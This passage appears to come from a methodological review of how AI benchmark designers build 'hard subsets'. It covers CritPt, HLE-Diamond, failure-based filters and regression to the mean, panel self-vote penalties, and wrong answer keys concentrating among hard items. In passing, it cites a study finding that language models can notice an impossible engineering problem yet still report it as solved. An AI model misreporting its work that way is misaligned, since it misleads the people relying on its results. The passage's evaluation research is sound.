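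Kordi and colleagues trained seven models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one difficulty bin at a time and measured the change in accuracy on the other nine. The gains were largest on neighbouring bins and shrank with distance, sometimes turning into losses. On MMLU-Pro, models trained on the easiest bin did well on nearby bins, but their accuracy fell quickly from about the middle of the difficulty range. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on the hardest bins lowered accuracy on the easy questions.

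Not all the datasets followed this pattern. Training on ARC made almost no difference at any level. On GSM8K, the Qwen models improved moderately across bins, but the Llama models mostly didn't.

Kordi and colleagues argue from these results that a model's success on hard problems does not prove it can solve easy ones, and they say Humanity's Last Exam provides limited information about easier questions. The experiment only partly supports this, because it measures the effect of training on one narrow slice of a dataset, which is not how developers build general-purpose models. The Qwen3 models, which had no such training, consistently did better on easier bins. For an ordinary model, a good score on hard items is therefore decent evidence of a good score on easier items from the same test.

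The warning applies especially when a developer has trained a model specifically on the kind of material in a hard subset. The score on that subset may then rise while the score on the rest of the benchmark stays the same or falls, which narrows the accuracy gap even though the model has not improved overall. Readers can see this change if the developer reports both scores.

### CritPt: research problems and their parts

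Designers can also define difficulty by the size of the task. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) does this for physics. More than 50 physicists wrote 71 challenges based on their own research. Each took over 40 hours of expert work. The physicists compare the challenges to warm-up exercises a supervisor might give a new graduate student. The answers are mostly precise numbers or long formulas, so guessing would score close to zero.

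The physicists also split each challenge into two to four smaller questions, called checkpoints, for a total of 190. A checkpoint can be an intermediate step, a simplified version of the problem or a special case. The one challenge that Zhu and colleagues published in full is about a code that detects errors in a quantum computer. The first checkpoint is to calculate how reliably a simple circuit prepares a certain state if each two-qubit gate has an error rate p, and the answer is (1 − 12p/15)². The second is to calculate the same thing after discarding the runs in which the code detects an error. The third uses a more complicated circuit with an extra qubit, and its answer is a ratio of two fifth-degree polynomials.

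The other 70 challenges and their 187 checkpoints form the test set. Zhu and colleagues ran every model five times on both the challenges and the checkpoints. They gave the checkpoints in order within one conversation, under two conditions. In one, the model had only its own earlier answers to build on, and in the other it received the correct answer to each checkpoint before the next. The table shows average accuracy in percent for some of the models.

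| Model | Challenges | Checkpoints | Checkpoints, with correct earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with code and web search | 12.6 | 21.4 | 24.5 |
| GPT-5 with code | 10.6 | 20.0 | 23.9 |
| GPT-5 | 5.7 | 15.3 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0 | 8.1 | 9.1 |
| o3 | 1.4 | 7.4 | 10.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

Every model did better on checkpoints than on challenges, so the size of the task does make a difference. This comparison isolates difficulty better than most comparisons between a hard subset and a full set, because the checkpoints are parts of the challenges and so cover a similar mix of topics. Condensed matter physics, for example, makes up 35% of the challenges and 37% of the checkpoints.

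The 9.6-point difference for GPT-5 is not quite an accuracy gap, because the challenges are not simply a subset of the checkpoints, although the two overlap. In the published example, the third checkpoint repeats the challenge question word for word. If the last checkpoint does this in every challenge, 70 of the 187 checkpoints are full challenges. If GPT-5 also did no better on those 70 than when they were posed separately, it would have scored about 21% on the other 117, and the difference between whole problems and smaller parts would be about 15 points.

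The last column of the table suggests that mistakes carried over from earlier steps explain only a small part of the models' failures on the challenges. When GPT-5 was given the correct earlier answers, its accuracy on checkpoints rose from 15.3% to 20.0%, so most of its failures came from steps that it couldn't do even with a correct starting point.

GPT-5's successes were also concentrated in a few problems. Challenges have 2.7 checkpoints on average. If GPT-5 had an independent 20% chance of passing each checkpoint, it would complete all of them about 1.4% of the time, but it solved 5.7% of the challenges, or four of the 70 in an average run. By a stricter count, it solved three consistently across the five runs. It seems to have been able to solve a handful of the challenges and almost none of the others, so its average accuracy is a poor guide to its performance on any single challenge.

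Being able to run code raised GPT-5's scores on both kinds of question by about the same amount, 4.9 points on challenges and 4.7 on checkpoints. The gap in points therefore hardly changed, but the ratio of its checkpoint score to its challenge score fell from 2.7 to 1.9. The tool made whole problems easier relative to checkpoints only if judged by the ratio, which is probably the more informative measure when scores are this low.

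Zhu and colleagues suggested that a benchmark like CritPt could remain difficult for new models for a substantial time. About a year later, the best score on the original challenges without code was 35.7%, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis. Part of the remaining shortfall comes from the test itself, because *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026) found that most of the supposed errors that experts re-examined came from flawed questions, answer keys or grading.

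### The hard subset of CritPt v2

The CritPt team has since released a revised version, CritPt v2, which again has 70 challenges in its test set. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) added CritPt v2 to its Intelligence Index, a combined score for comparing models, but counted only a private hard subset of 40 challenges. Models can run code when they attempt these challenges, so scores on the new version aren't comparable with those in the table above.

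CritPt defined difficulty by the size of the task, but Artificial Analysis chose the 40 challenges in the hard subset by model failures, not by length or number of checkpoints. It removed the 30 challenges that seven leading models had all solved in all five attempts and kept the rest. This filter is very lenient, because a challenge stays in if any of the 35 attempts failed. If every model solved a certain challenge 98% of the time and the attempts were independent, the challenge would still have about an even chance of counting as hard, since 1 − 0.98³⁵ = 0.51.

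This rule has an odd consequence for the seven models on the panel. In the runs used for the selection, they all scored 100% on the remainder, because that is how Artificial Analysis defined it. If such a model's accuracy on the hard subset is h percent, its score on the full set can only be

A_full = (30 × 100 + 40h) / 70

and its accuracy gap is 3/7 of (100 − h). A panel model with 50% on the hard subset has 71.4% on the full set and a gap of 21.4 points. One with 30% has 60% and a gap of 30 points. For these models the gap adds no information to the hard score, and comparing their gaps is just a roundabout way of comparing their hard scores.

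However, the filter does little harm to a ranking. Each panel model answers the same number of the 30 easy problems correctly, so removing them doesn't change the order of the seven models. It only widens the gaps between their scores, so a 4-point lead on all 70 problems becomes a 7-point lead on the remaining 40. The full set is a better test for weaker models that fail some of the 30 easy problems, because the hard subset doesn't count those failures.

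### HLE-Diamond

The Intelligence Index also switched from *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) to a smaller version called HLE-Diamond. The original has 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects, and its organisers had already rejected questions that the leading models of the time could answer.

HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Artificial Analysis says its makers built it by cleaning and refining the original HLE questions with help from research communities. That description includes no rule favouring harder questions, so HLE-Diamond may not be a hard subset like GPQA Diamond, despite the similar name. If its makers did not also select for difficulty, it is only a cleaned subset, and the difference between a model's scores on HLE and HLE-Diamond is not an accuracy gap in the sense used here.

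We can't tell whether the new version is harder just from how it was built. Repairing faulty questions should raise scores, because models now get credit for correct answers that were previously marked wrong. Other changes could lower scores. The share of questions with an image has roughly doubled to 27%, from about 14% in the original by Scale AI's count. If all 272 image questions come from the original, the makers kept about four-fifths of its image questions but only a third of its text-only questions.

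Images affect scores because some models cannot process them. Artificial Analysis gives a text-only model the wording of each question without the picture and counts all 1,000 questions in its score, so the model has to guess on more than a quarter of the test. The firm's results for the old version covered only the 2,158 questions without images, and it warns against comparing the two sets of results directly. Testing whether HLE-Diamond is harder would require running the same models on its text questions and on the original text questions that its makers left out, after correcting both sets of answer keys.

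Questions can also be divided by whether they test reasoning or knowledge, but this doesn't rank them by difficulty, and a model can be better at either kind. This split may be more useful than a hard subset to someone deciding how to use a model, because only a weakness in knowledge suggests giving the model access to documents.

### What each definition can justify

A subset based on human performance helps show who can check a model's answers. If a model gets a GPQA Diamond question wrong, a user from another field will probably not notice, even with a search engine and half an hour. This affects how much damage an error might do, but it is little help in estimating how often the model makes one. GPT-4, for example, was wrong about 60% of the time on all three GPQA sets.

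The labels are also less certain than they look, because each depends on very few people. If a question is so obscure that all three non-experts can only guess, at least two will guess correctly about 16% of the time, and the question will be left out of the Diamond set. More non-experts per question would reduce this error, but expert questions are already expensive to write and check.

Subsets defined by task features support more practical claims, because a user can often change the feature. The CritPt results suggest that in 2025 a physicist would have got more out of GPT-5 by asking for parts of a calculation than by handing over the whole problem. But designers may choose a feature that makes no difference to the model, as happened with the longer logical expressions in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, so they still need to run models to check.

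When a hard subset is defined by human performance or by features of the task, its designers can choose the items before they test any models. This is the main statistical advantage of both definitions over a filter based on model failures. The designers did not use any model's mistakes to select the questions in GPQA Diamond or to decide which CritPt problems count as whole challenges. If a model was unlucky on some items when the designers tested it, those errors did not put the items in the hard subset, so they do not explain any gap that appears.

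## How much of the gap the selection rule itself produces

Suppose a model has the same 70% chance of getting each of 1,000 items right. The designers run it once and keep the roughly 300 items it gets wrong as the hard subset. If they score those same answers, the model gets about 70% on the full set and 0% on the hard subset, a gap of about 70 points. If they run the model again on the hard subset, it gets about 70% right and the gap disappears.

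The model missed those 300 items only by chance. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which a group picked for extreme results on one measurement tends to have less extreme results on the next, because chance contributed to the first. The model's score on the other 700 items would instead fall in a second run. It scored 100% on them in the first run because the designers had taken out all its mistakes, and it would score about 70% in the second.

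If some items are harder than others, part of the gap remains when the model is run again. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of the items and a 50% chance on the other half. It still averages 70% and gets about 300 items wrong, 50 from the easier half and 250 from the harder half. In a second run, it would get 45 of the 50 and 125 of the 250 right, or 57% overall. The gap is still 70 points on the stored answers but only 13 in the second run.

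More generally, let μ be the model's average chance of success and σ² the variance of that chance from item to item. If designers keep the items that the model failed in one run, the expected gap in a fresh run is

gap = σ² / (1 − μ)

The gap is 0.04/0.3, or about 13 points, in the second example and zero in the first, where the variance is zero. With the stored answers, the gap is always μ, whatever the variance. A score of 0% on the answers used to select the items therefore gives no information about how hard the items are. Neuroscientists call this kind of circular analysis double dipping, as when researchers pick the brain regions with the strongest response and then use the same data to measure how strong the response is.

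*Humanity's Last Exam* is a real case of the opening example. It excluded questions that leading models answered correctly, yet some of the same models later scored a few percent on the finished test rather than zero. The paper attributes this to noise in the models' answers. Because the later scores were still so low, bad luck can't have caused most of the original failures.

More attempts per item also reduce the role of luck. *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of models that train on their own output, ran a model eight times on each problem and selected problems by how often it succeeded. The average success rate on the selected problems was 52.2% in those eight attempts and 55.2% in 128 new ones. The study used the new attempts as its baseline from then on, so that a rebound from the selection would not be mistaken for an improvement.

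A rebound can also look like progress from one model to the next. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compares models from the Llama and Qwen families item by item. Items that started with low accuracy mostly improved and items that started with high accuracy mostly got worse, which the study attributes partly to regression to the mean. Regression can't explain all of this, because the subjects that got worse differed between the two families, and regression alone wouldn't lower accuracy in physics for one family and in law for the other.

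### A panel member's own vote

Most filters use several models and keep an item only if enough of them fail it, so one model's chance errors matter less. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) proves that counting a model's own answers in the filter can still lower its score on the kept items but can never raise it.

In this example, adapted from Li's, a panel of four models keeps an item if fewer than half of them (one or none) get it right. The panel consists of models B, C and D, plus either A or E.

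| Item | How many of B, C and D are right | A | E | Kept if A votes | Kept if E votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | right | right | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0 | wrong | wrong | yes | yes |
| 3 | 1 | wrong | right | yes | no |
| 4 | 1 | right | wrong | no | yes |
| 5 | 2 | right | right | no | no |
| 6 | 3 | wrong | wrong | no | no |

A and E each get three of the six items right. If A is on the panel, the filter keeps items 1, 2 and 3, of which A gets one right and E gets two. If E is on the panel instead, the filter keeps items 1, 2 and 4, of which E gets one right and A gets two. In both cases, the model on the panel scores half as high as the other.

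Only the selection of items 3 and 4 depends on whether A or E is the fourth model. On both, the other three models are exactly at the threshold, and A and E disagree. Using A instead of E can only add items that A got wrong and remove items that A got right, so it can't raise A's average on the subset.

To put a size on this, let e be the number of items kept only if A votes and l the number kept only if E votes. Let s be A's score on the items kept if E votes, and n the number of items kept if A votes. The penalty, which is how much A loses by voting, is

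penalty = (e·s + l·(1 − s)) / n

In the example, this is (2/3 + 1/3)/3, or 33 points. None of the terms can be negative, whatever the panel, threshold or items, provided that evaluators score the same answers that were used to select the hard subset. Since A's full-set score doesn't depend on the panel, each point of penalty also adds a point to A's accuracy gap.

The result compares A's score when it is on the panel with its score when it is not. A strong model can still score highest on items it helped to choose, as o3 did in two of DeonticBench's domains.

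### The size of the penalty

Li measured the penalty by applying published filter rules to archived results. For BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 programming tasks, Li drew 100 random panels of each size and kept the tasks that fewer than half of a panel solved. Li then replaced the member under study with an outside model and, in a separate comparison, replaced a different member with that same model. The penalty is the difference between the studied member's scores on the two resulting sets of tasks.

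A panel member lost 4.1 points when the panel had eight models and 0.4 when it had 96. Across all the sizes Li tried, this loss was close to 35 points divided by the number of models. It shrinks because a model's vote affects whether an item is selected only when the other members' votes are exactly at the threshold, and in a large panel this happens for few items.

For MMLU, Li used the rule behind MMLU-Pro, which removes questions that more than half of the panel answers correctly. The penalty was larger, at 6.5 points with eight models, and shrank more slowly as the panel grew, to 1.0 point with 64.

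Actual panels are usually at the small end of this range. MMLU-Pro used eight models, CritPt v2 seven and DeonticBench three. If other majority rules behave like these two, a member of an eight-model panel loses roughly 4 to 6 points. This is a substantial part of a 20-point gap, but far less than the 70 points in the opening example, where one model's failures alone determined which questions were selected.

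### Weaknesses that persist in new answers

A fresh run helps only if the model's answers vary between runs. A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt will fail the same items again, even if it failed them because of an accident of wording, so changing the prompt is a stricter test.

Each BigCodeBench task comes in two formats, a detailed technical description called Complete and a shorter instruction in ordinary language called Instruct. Li had panels of eight models vote with their Complete answers, then scored the same models on their Instruct answers. They lost 1.2 points on Instruct, compared with 4.1 on the Complete answers used for the vote. Models outside the panel showed almost no such change. For panels of 4 to 64 models, whichever format was used for the vote, the penalty on the other format was always 31% to 34% of the penalty on the voting format.

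About two-thirds of the penalty therefore comes from failures that disappear when the format changes. The other third comes from tasks that are hard for the panel member in both formats. That difficulty is real for the panel member, but it exaggerates how hard the subset is for other models, because the filter selects tasks that the panel's models are especially weak on.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found early signs that the selection rule itself can produce a gap. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, they filtered four language tests against each of 18 models separately. For each model, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representations of the examples and removed the examples that most of the classifiers got right. On a test of whether one sentence implies another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before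 filtering. After filtering against the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

Phang and colleagues found that almost every model fell several places in the ranking when the test had been filtered against a model with the same pretraining, and none rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at the bottom. The models they scored were trained separately from the ones they used for filtering, so the drops did not come only from scoring the same answers twice.

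They found a similar pattern in a test whose human writers had tried to fool particular models. On two rounds written against the model RoBERTa-large, most models scored near chance, and RoBERTa-large scored well below it. They recommend against using the filter model's own score to measure the filtered test's difficulty.

Some of the penalty can also fall on other models from the same family. Li compared eight-model panels that had four members from one family with panels that kept one of the four and replaced the other three with similarly able models from other families. Non-voting models from that family scored 0.66 points lower (95% interval 0.51 to 0.80) on the items chosen by the concentrated panel, relative to similar models from unaffected families. Li detected the effect in every family except Mistral's, six of the seven, and it was always smaller than one point.

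This effect is small compared with the penalty from a model's own vote. GPT-6 Astra didn't exist when OpenAI chose HealthBench Hard, so that penalty doesn't apply to it, although it may share weaknesses with older GPT models. An effect of about a point would explain little of its gap of more than 20 points.

### Effects on the order of models

If a filter lowered every model's score by the same number of points, their ranking would not change. To measure how much real subsets change the ranking, Li compared models in pairs and counted how often the one that scored higher on the full benchmark scored lower on the subset. Some models with close scores will switch order on any small subset by chance, so Li repeated the count for random subsets of the same size. The last column shows the range that contains 95% of the counts from random subsets.

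| Subset | How designers chose it | Pairs of models | Pairs that swapped | Random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | scope of the task | 276 | 4 | 1–9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | human review of validity | 276 | 2 | 0–6 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | model failures and task features | 11,628 | 935 | 615–975 |
| MMLU questions kept by MMLU-Pro | model failures, then review | 2,775 | 261 | 16–39 |

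(For MMLU, the random subsets also have the same number of questions from each subject.)

The two SWE-bench subsets are useful for comparison because their tasks were not chosen using model results. BigCodeBench-Hard does use model failures to select tasks, but its 148 tasks changed the order of models no more than 148 random tasks might, although the number of changes is near the top of the range expected from random tasks. Li could not establish a reversal in any of the four rows, where a reversal is a pair in which each model is clearly ahead on one of the two sets. That standard is hard to meet with thousands of pairs and a small subset, so Li may have missed some real reversals.

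The MMLU result looks much worse, with about seven times as many swaps as the upper end of the random range. Most of these swaps involve models that scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. The 31 weakest of the models unrelated to the panel scored between 24.2% and 27.3% on the kept questions, so their order is mostly noise. Among the 35 models that scored at least 30%, only 7 of 595 pairs swapped, which is within the range of 1 to 8 for random subsets.

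The ranking did change for one model family, Llama 2. Four of the eight votes on MMLU-Pro's panel came from these models, which Meta released in 2023. When Li added 79 models that other developers had built from the panel's models, 36 reversals became clear, and the model that fell behind was always a descendant of Llama 2.

Li tested whether harder questions reorder models regardless of how designers choose them, by comparing the kept questions with random subsets matched on subject, estimated difficulty and the position of the correct option. Pairs of unrelated models swapped order 113 times on the kept questions and 46 to 63 times on the matched subsets, but the excess again came from models scoring near chance. Among 770 pairs of a Llama-2-7b descendant and an unrelated model, 315 swapped order on the kept questions, compared with 34 to 44 on the matched subsets.

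Five of MMLU-Pro's panel models also have archived results on the original questions. On the kept questions, they scored an average of 1.7 points lower than models of similar overall accuracy. None of the 53,130 groups of five comparable models from outside the panel had so large a shortfall. The results varied widely by model. Llama-2-13b scored 5.4 points lower than comparable models and Llama-2-7b 2.0 points lower, while Yi-6B scored 1.1 points higher. On MMLU-Pro's rewritten questions, which have up to ten options, six panel models had a similar average shortfall of 1.6 points, but about one in seven comparable groups did at least as badly, so this shortfall could easily be chance.

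These results have several limits, none of which affects the proof about a member's own vote. MMLU-Pro's designers reviewed the questions after filtering, and the published data don't show which questions the reviewers removed and which the models' votes removed. The matched random subsets were still up to about two points easier than the kept questions. Li had only one archived run per model and prompt format, drew panels at random although designers choose theirs, and identified model families from the models' names. The estimate of the penalty's size comes from only two benchmarks, neither in medicine or law.

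### MedPRMBench

*MedPRMBench* uses a seemingly harsh filter that hardly lowers scores. It keeps an item only if GPT-4o-mini failed the original question eight times, each faulty step contains only one type of error, and the planted error leaves the final answer unchanged. From the items that passed, it selects the 700 with the lowest severity scores.

Each score is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding faulty steps and one for accepting sound ones, so it differs somewhat from plain accuracy. The nine models lost only 1.5 points on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost the most, at 3.5 points. GPT-5.4 lost 2.6, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 1.7, and DeepSeek-V3.2 lost none.

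GPT-4o-mini was not one of the nine scored models, so none of them could have scored lower because of its own vote in the filter. Even if GPT-4o-mini had been scored, the filter would not have used the answers being graded, because its stored answers were to medical questions and the benchmark asks models to check someone else's reasoning. We therefore can't use the small drop to estimate how much a filter contributes when the scored models also form the panel and do the same task in both roles, as they often do elsewhere.

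### Fresh runs, outside models and disclosure

The easiest remedy is to discard the answers used to select the subset and run the panel models again on the full set. This removes the part of the gap that comes from luck. Several new runs are better than one, and using a second prompt format also removes failures that depend on the prompt's wording.

Testing for weaknesses that persist in new answers requires models that took no part in the selection. If panel models have much larger gaps than outside models of similar overall accuracy, the filter is a likely cause of the difference. An evaluator can also select the items using models from one group of developers and score only models from other developers. Li notes that this prevents a model from helping to select the items it is scored on, but some of the effect could remain if models from different developers are related.

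A larger panel reduces the penalty for a member's own vote, but in Li's tests it didn't reduce the extra penalty from other members of the same family. Spreading the seats over more families helped the family that had held half of them, but in most cases the non-voting models of families that gained a seat lost between 0.05 and 0.26 points. Nobody has tested whether a more spread-out panel gives a better ranking.

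Readers can't check how much of the gap comes from the selection rule unless the designers publish how they made the subset. Li recommends that they name the panel's models and their families, state the selection rule and how it handles ties, and keep each model's result on every item. Anyone who later compares models should report panel members and models from the same families separately, and say whether the scored answers are the same ones used to select the subset.

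*FinExam-10K* follows much of this advice. It used a fixed panel of 17 models and called an item hard if the share of correct answers, balanced across groups of the panel's models, was a third or less. It also states that the difficulty bands describe that panel. The hard band makes up 14.1% of the full set and includes 188 items that all 17 models got wrong. Every panel model scores 0% on those items in the original run by definition, so measuring how hard they are requires new runs or new models. If the filter behaved like the ones Li replayed, being one of the 17 panel models would lower a model's score on the hard band by about 2 to 4 points, though the different scoring and threshold make this a rough guess.

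### Constructed hard items

Designers can avoid the circularity by making items harder instead of selecting the ones that models fail. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* uses both methods on the same test, in which seven models judge which of two answers is better when one contains a planted error.

The empirical hard subset contains the 245 of 2,092 items that at least one of the seven judges got wrong. The researchers constructed another 139 by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to add a minor flaw to the good answer and one or two true statements to the bad one, while leaving the planted error in place. They did not use the judges' mistakes to pick these items.

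Invented facts account for 62% of the items in the empirical subset but only 28% of those in the constructed subset, so the fairest comparison uses only items with that type of error. The table gives accuracy in percent and the drop from accuracy on all items of this type. The last column is not strictly an accuracy gap, because the constructed items are altered versions of ordinary ones.

| Judge | All | Empirical | Constructed | Drop, empirical | Drop, constructed |
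|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97 | 92.4 | 80.8 | 5 | 16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94 | 82.2 | 76.9 | 12 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92 | 76.3 | 71.8 | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91 | 73.2 | 66.7 | 18 | 24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81 | 57.2 | 56.4 | 24 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 40.5 | 42.3 | 40 | 38 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67 | 12.5 | 26.9 | 55 | 40 |

The judges' accuracy drops by 5 to 55 points on the empirical items and by 16 to 40 points on the constructed items. The filter seems to have exaggerated the differences between the judges. One failure is enough to put an item in the empirical subset, and weak judges fail most often, so the subset consists largely of items they got wrong. Sonnet made few of those mistakes and does well on the subset, while GPT-4o-mini scores 12.5%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

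Even so, the two subsets rank the judges in the same order, and GPT-4o-mini does badly on both, so its weakness is real, though the empirical filter exaggerates it. There are only 39 constructed items of this type, so each score in that column could be off by 10 points or more.

Haiku probably does outperform Sonnet when the planted error is a missing condition, such as an exception to a legal rule, although this advantage appeared in the empirical subset and not in the constructed one. Haiku scored 11 points higher on the empirical items. Sonnet scored 3 points higher on the constructed items, a difference well within the margin of error. Only 30 constructed items test this type of error, which may be too few to detect Haiku's advantage. On the full, unfiltered set of 523 items of this type, Haiku scored 93% and Sonnet 86%.

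Construction can also introduce its own quirks. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a usable pair in fewer than half of its attempts, and the pairs it could produce may not resemble the difficult cases people write. It was also one of the seven judges, although it ranked only third overall on its own items.

When a program can generate the problems, building a hard set requires neither a panel nor a model as writer. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) describes a hard set of 134 items chosen by a score that uses no model answers. The score depends on whether an obvious shortcut fails, how sensitive the solution is to small changes in the numbers, and how many physical regimes the problem passes through. For another part of the benchmark, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 5 to screen whole families of problems, generated new items from the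 four families they kept, and fixed the test before giving it to any model. A chance failure on one item during screening therefore couldn't put that item in the test, though the screening may still have favoured families that are hard for Sonnet 5 in particular.

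## Wrong answer keys and grading errors among the hard questions

New runs and outside models can reveal failures that came from bad luck or from one panel's weaknesses, but not a wrong answer key, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong on every run. A failure filter can keep ambiguous questions in the same way, along with sound questions whose grader rejects right answers written in an unexpected form.

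Let π be the share of all items with a wrong key, c the share of those wrong-key items that pass the filter, and f the share of all items that pass it. Out of N items, πN have wrong keys and πcN of these pass, while fN items pass in total. The share of wrong keys in the hard subset is therefore

θ = πc / f

Suppose 5% of the keys in a 1,000-item benchmark are wrong, and a filter keeps 10% of the items, including all those with wrong keys. The hard subset then has 100 items, 50 of which have wrong keys. The formula gives the same result, 0.05 × 1 / 0.10 = 0.5. This rise in the share of wrong keys, here from 5% to 50%, is called error enrichment.

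A model that always gave the right answer would score 95% on this benchmark and 50% on its hard subset, a 45-point gap due entirely to wrong keys. If a model makes mistakes but never matches a wrong key, its score on the hard subset is (1 − θ) times its accuracy on the sound items. A score of 40% would mean that it got 80% of the sound items right.

Since c can't exceed 1, a filter can multiply the share of wrong keys by at most 1/f. A filter that keeps half the items can at most double the share, and one that keeps 4% could multiply it by up to 25. In practice c is often well below 1, because models sometimes make the same mistake as the person who wrote the key.

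### Relabelled photographs

Measuring enrichment requires a large test whose answer keys people have checked one by one. The best example so far is the set of 50,000 validation images from ImageNet, a standard test for image classifiers, programs that assign each picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Each image has a label that serves as its answer key, and two teams have since had people check the labels again. In the newer check, annotators drew a box around every noticeable object. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, counted a label as wrong if none of these boxes contained an object of that category, which was the case for 11.1% of the images.

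Guo then filtered for images that classifiers got wrong, using different panels drawn from a pool of 103. One common classifier got a quarter of the images wrong, and 28% of those had a wrong label. All 66 classifiers in the main group got the same 1,892 images wrong, and 61% of those had a wrong label. By the formula, this stricter filter kept only about a fifth of the wrongly labelled images, but it kept fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

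Another 26% were correctly labelled but showed several objects, any of which a classifier might reasonably name, so they weren't hard in the intended sense either. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that none of the 66 classifiers recognised.

Both relabellings show the same pattern, though the numbers differ. The older check, in which raters accepted or rejected categories that models had proposed, found that 15.7% of labels were wrong overall and 69% were wrong among the 1,892 survivors. The two checks agree on whether a label is right for 86% of images.

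Each time the share of surviving images halved, the share of wrong labels among them rose by a factor of about 1.4. Guo fitted this curve to the 66 classifiers and tested it on 36 others trained on different data, where its predictions were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points. Guo also applied the filters from three published benchmarks to the ImageNet images, and tried the strictest filter on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of 10,000 photographs collected in the same way.

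| Filter | Images kept (%) | Wrong labels, predicted (%) | Wrong labels, measured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D (four models fail) | 10.8 | 41.5 | 41.4 |
| ImageNet-Hard (one model fails on 324 crops) | 3.3 | 47.3 | 53.6 |
| ImageNet-A (one model, 200 categories) | 2.3 | 60.4 | 24.1 |
| ImageNet-V2 (all 66 models fail) | 7.3 | 45.7 | 66.7 |

The predictions in the last two rows are clearly wrong. ImageNet-A's filter let the classifier choose among only 200 of the 1,000 categories. When Guo allowed all 1,000, the filter kept more images and the prediction was off by only 4 points. A classifier that can't choose the pictured object's category may choose the wrong label instead, and the filter then removes the image.

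The curve predicted too few wrong labels on both ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with only 0.8% wrong labels. The strictest CIFAR-10 filters left between 13 and 36 images, about half of which had wrong labels. Guo's explanation is that the best classifiers rarely miss a correctly labelled CIFAR-10 image, so few correctly labelled images pass the filter. If this holds for text, filtering a nearly saturated benchmark with the strongest available models is the method most likely to produce a hard subset full of errors.

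People can remove many of these errors after filtering. ImageNet-A used annotators to pick out clear pictures of single objects. One volunteer checked a sample of the finished set for Guo and found that about 10% of the labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. ImageNet-Hard removed 2,280 images with debatable labels, but for 32% of the images it took from ImageNet, none of the accepted labels is correct.

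Correcting the labels doesn't always raise scores much. On the ImageNet part of ImageNet-Hard, the best model's score rose from 64.3% to 65.3% when Guo accepted only the categories that annotators had found in each picture. The model gained credit for a quarter of the answers previously marked wrong, but lost credit for 13% of those previously marked right, because they matched labels for things that weren't in the picture. The ranking also changed little, with no top-ten model moving more than two places.

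Accuracy on the hard images rises when those with labelling errors are removed, but the remaining images are still difficult. In Guo's analysis, the 36 other models averaged 22% on the 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers missed. They averaged 44% on the 444 of these images that both relabellings confirmed as showing only the labelled category.

All of this evidence is about images. The formula holds for any test, but π and c must be measured for each one, and Guo's curve was off by about 10 points on average even on new sets of photographs. Guo is preparing a companion paper on text benchmarks. For now, the evidence on expert questions comes from audits of particular tests, most of which did not fully check the answer keys for both easy and hard items.

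### Wrong keys and the format of the answer

One audit in atmospheric science suggests that defective questions lower measured accuracy less when a test offers answer options. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined an older test with 670 multiple-choice calculation questions generated from 67 templates, and flagged 19 of the templates as defective. Removing the questions from those templates raised accuracy by 6 to 18 points when models had to compute the answer with a program, but by only 2 to 6 points when they could choose from four options.

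When a model computes a value that isn't among the options in a multiple-choice question, it often picks the nearest one. If the key wrongly lists that option as correct, the model gets credit for an answer it didn't reach, and the question is less likely to be counted as hard. Hard subsets with free-form answers are therefore likely to contain more wrong keys than multiple-choice ones, other things being equal.

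### An audit of six physics benchmarks

The largest recent audit in an expert domain covers physics. Sous, Ansari and colleagues, most of them at Yale University, had physicists check questions from six benchmarks on which leading models still seemed to do badly. UGPhysics, PRISM-Physics and PHYBench draw on existing exercises and exams. CMT-Benchmark (on condensed matter theory), CritPt (the set of research-style challenges) and the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam contain original questions from experts.

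For the first three and Humanity's Last Exam, the team reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt in a separate run. The model had up to five attempts at each question on Humanity's Last Exam and PHYBench, and one on the others. For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, reviewers checked questions regardless of whether the model had failed them.

The reviewers sorted the cases into three groups. In a benchmark error, the question or its answer key is flawed. In a grader error, the question and key are sound and the model's answer is correct, but the grading program marks that answer wrong. The remaining cases are model errors. The table gives the counts and GPT-5.6 Sol's average score over four attempts (five for CritPt before the audit).

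| Benchmark | Items, before → after | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | Score before (%) | Score after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5 | 90.2 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0 | 94.6 |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0 | 92.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 202 → 116 | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3 | 78.7 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 30 | unknown | 2 | 61.0 | 87.2 |
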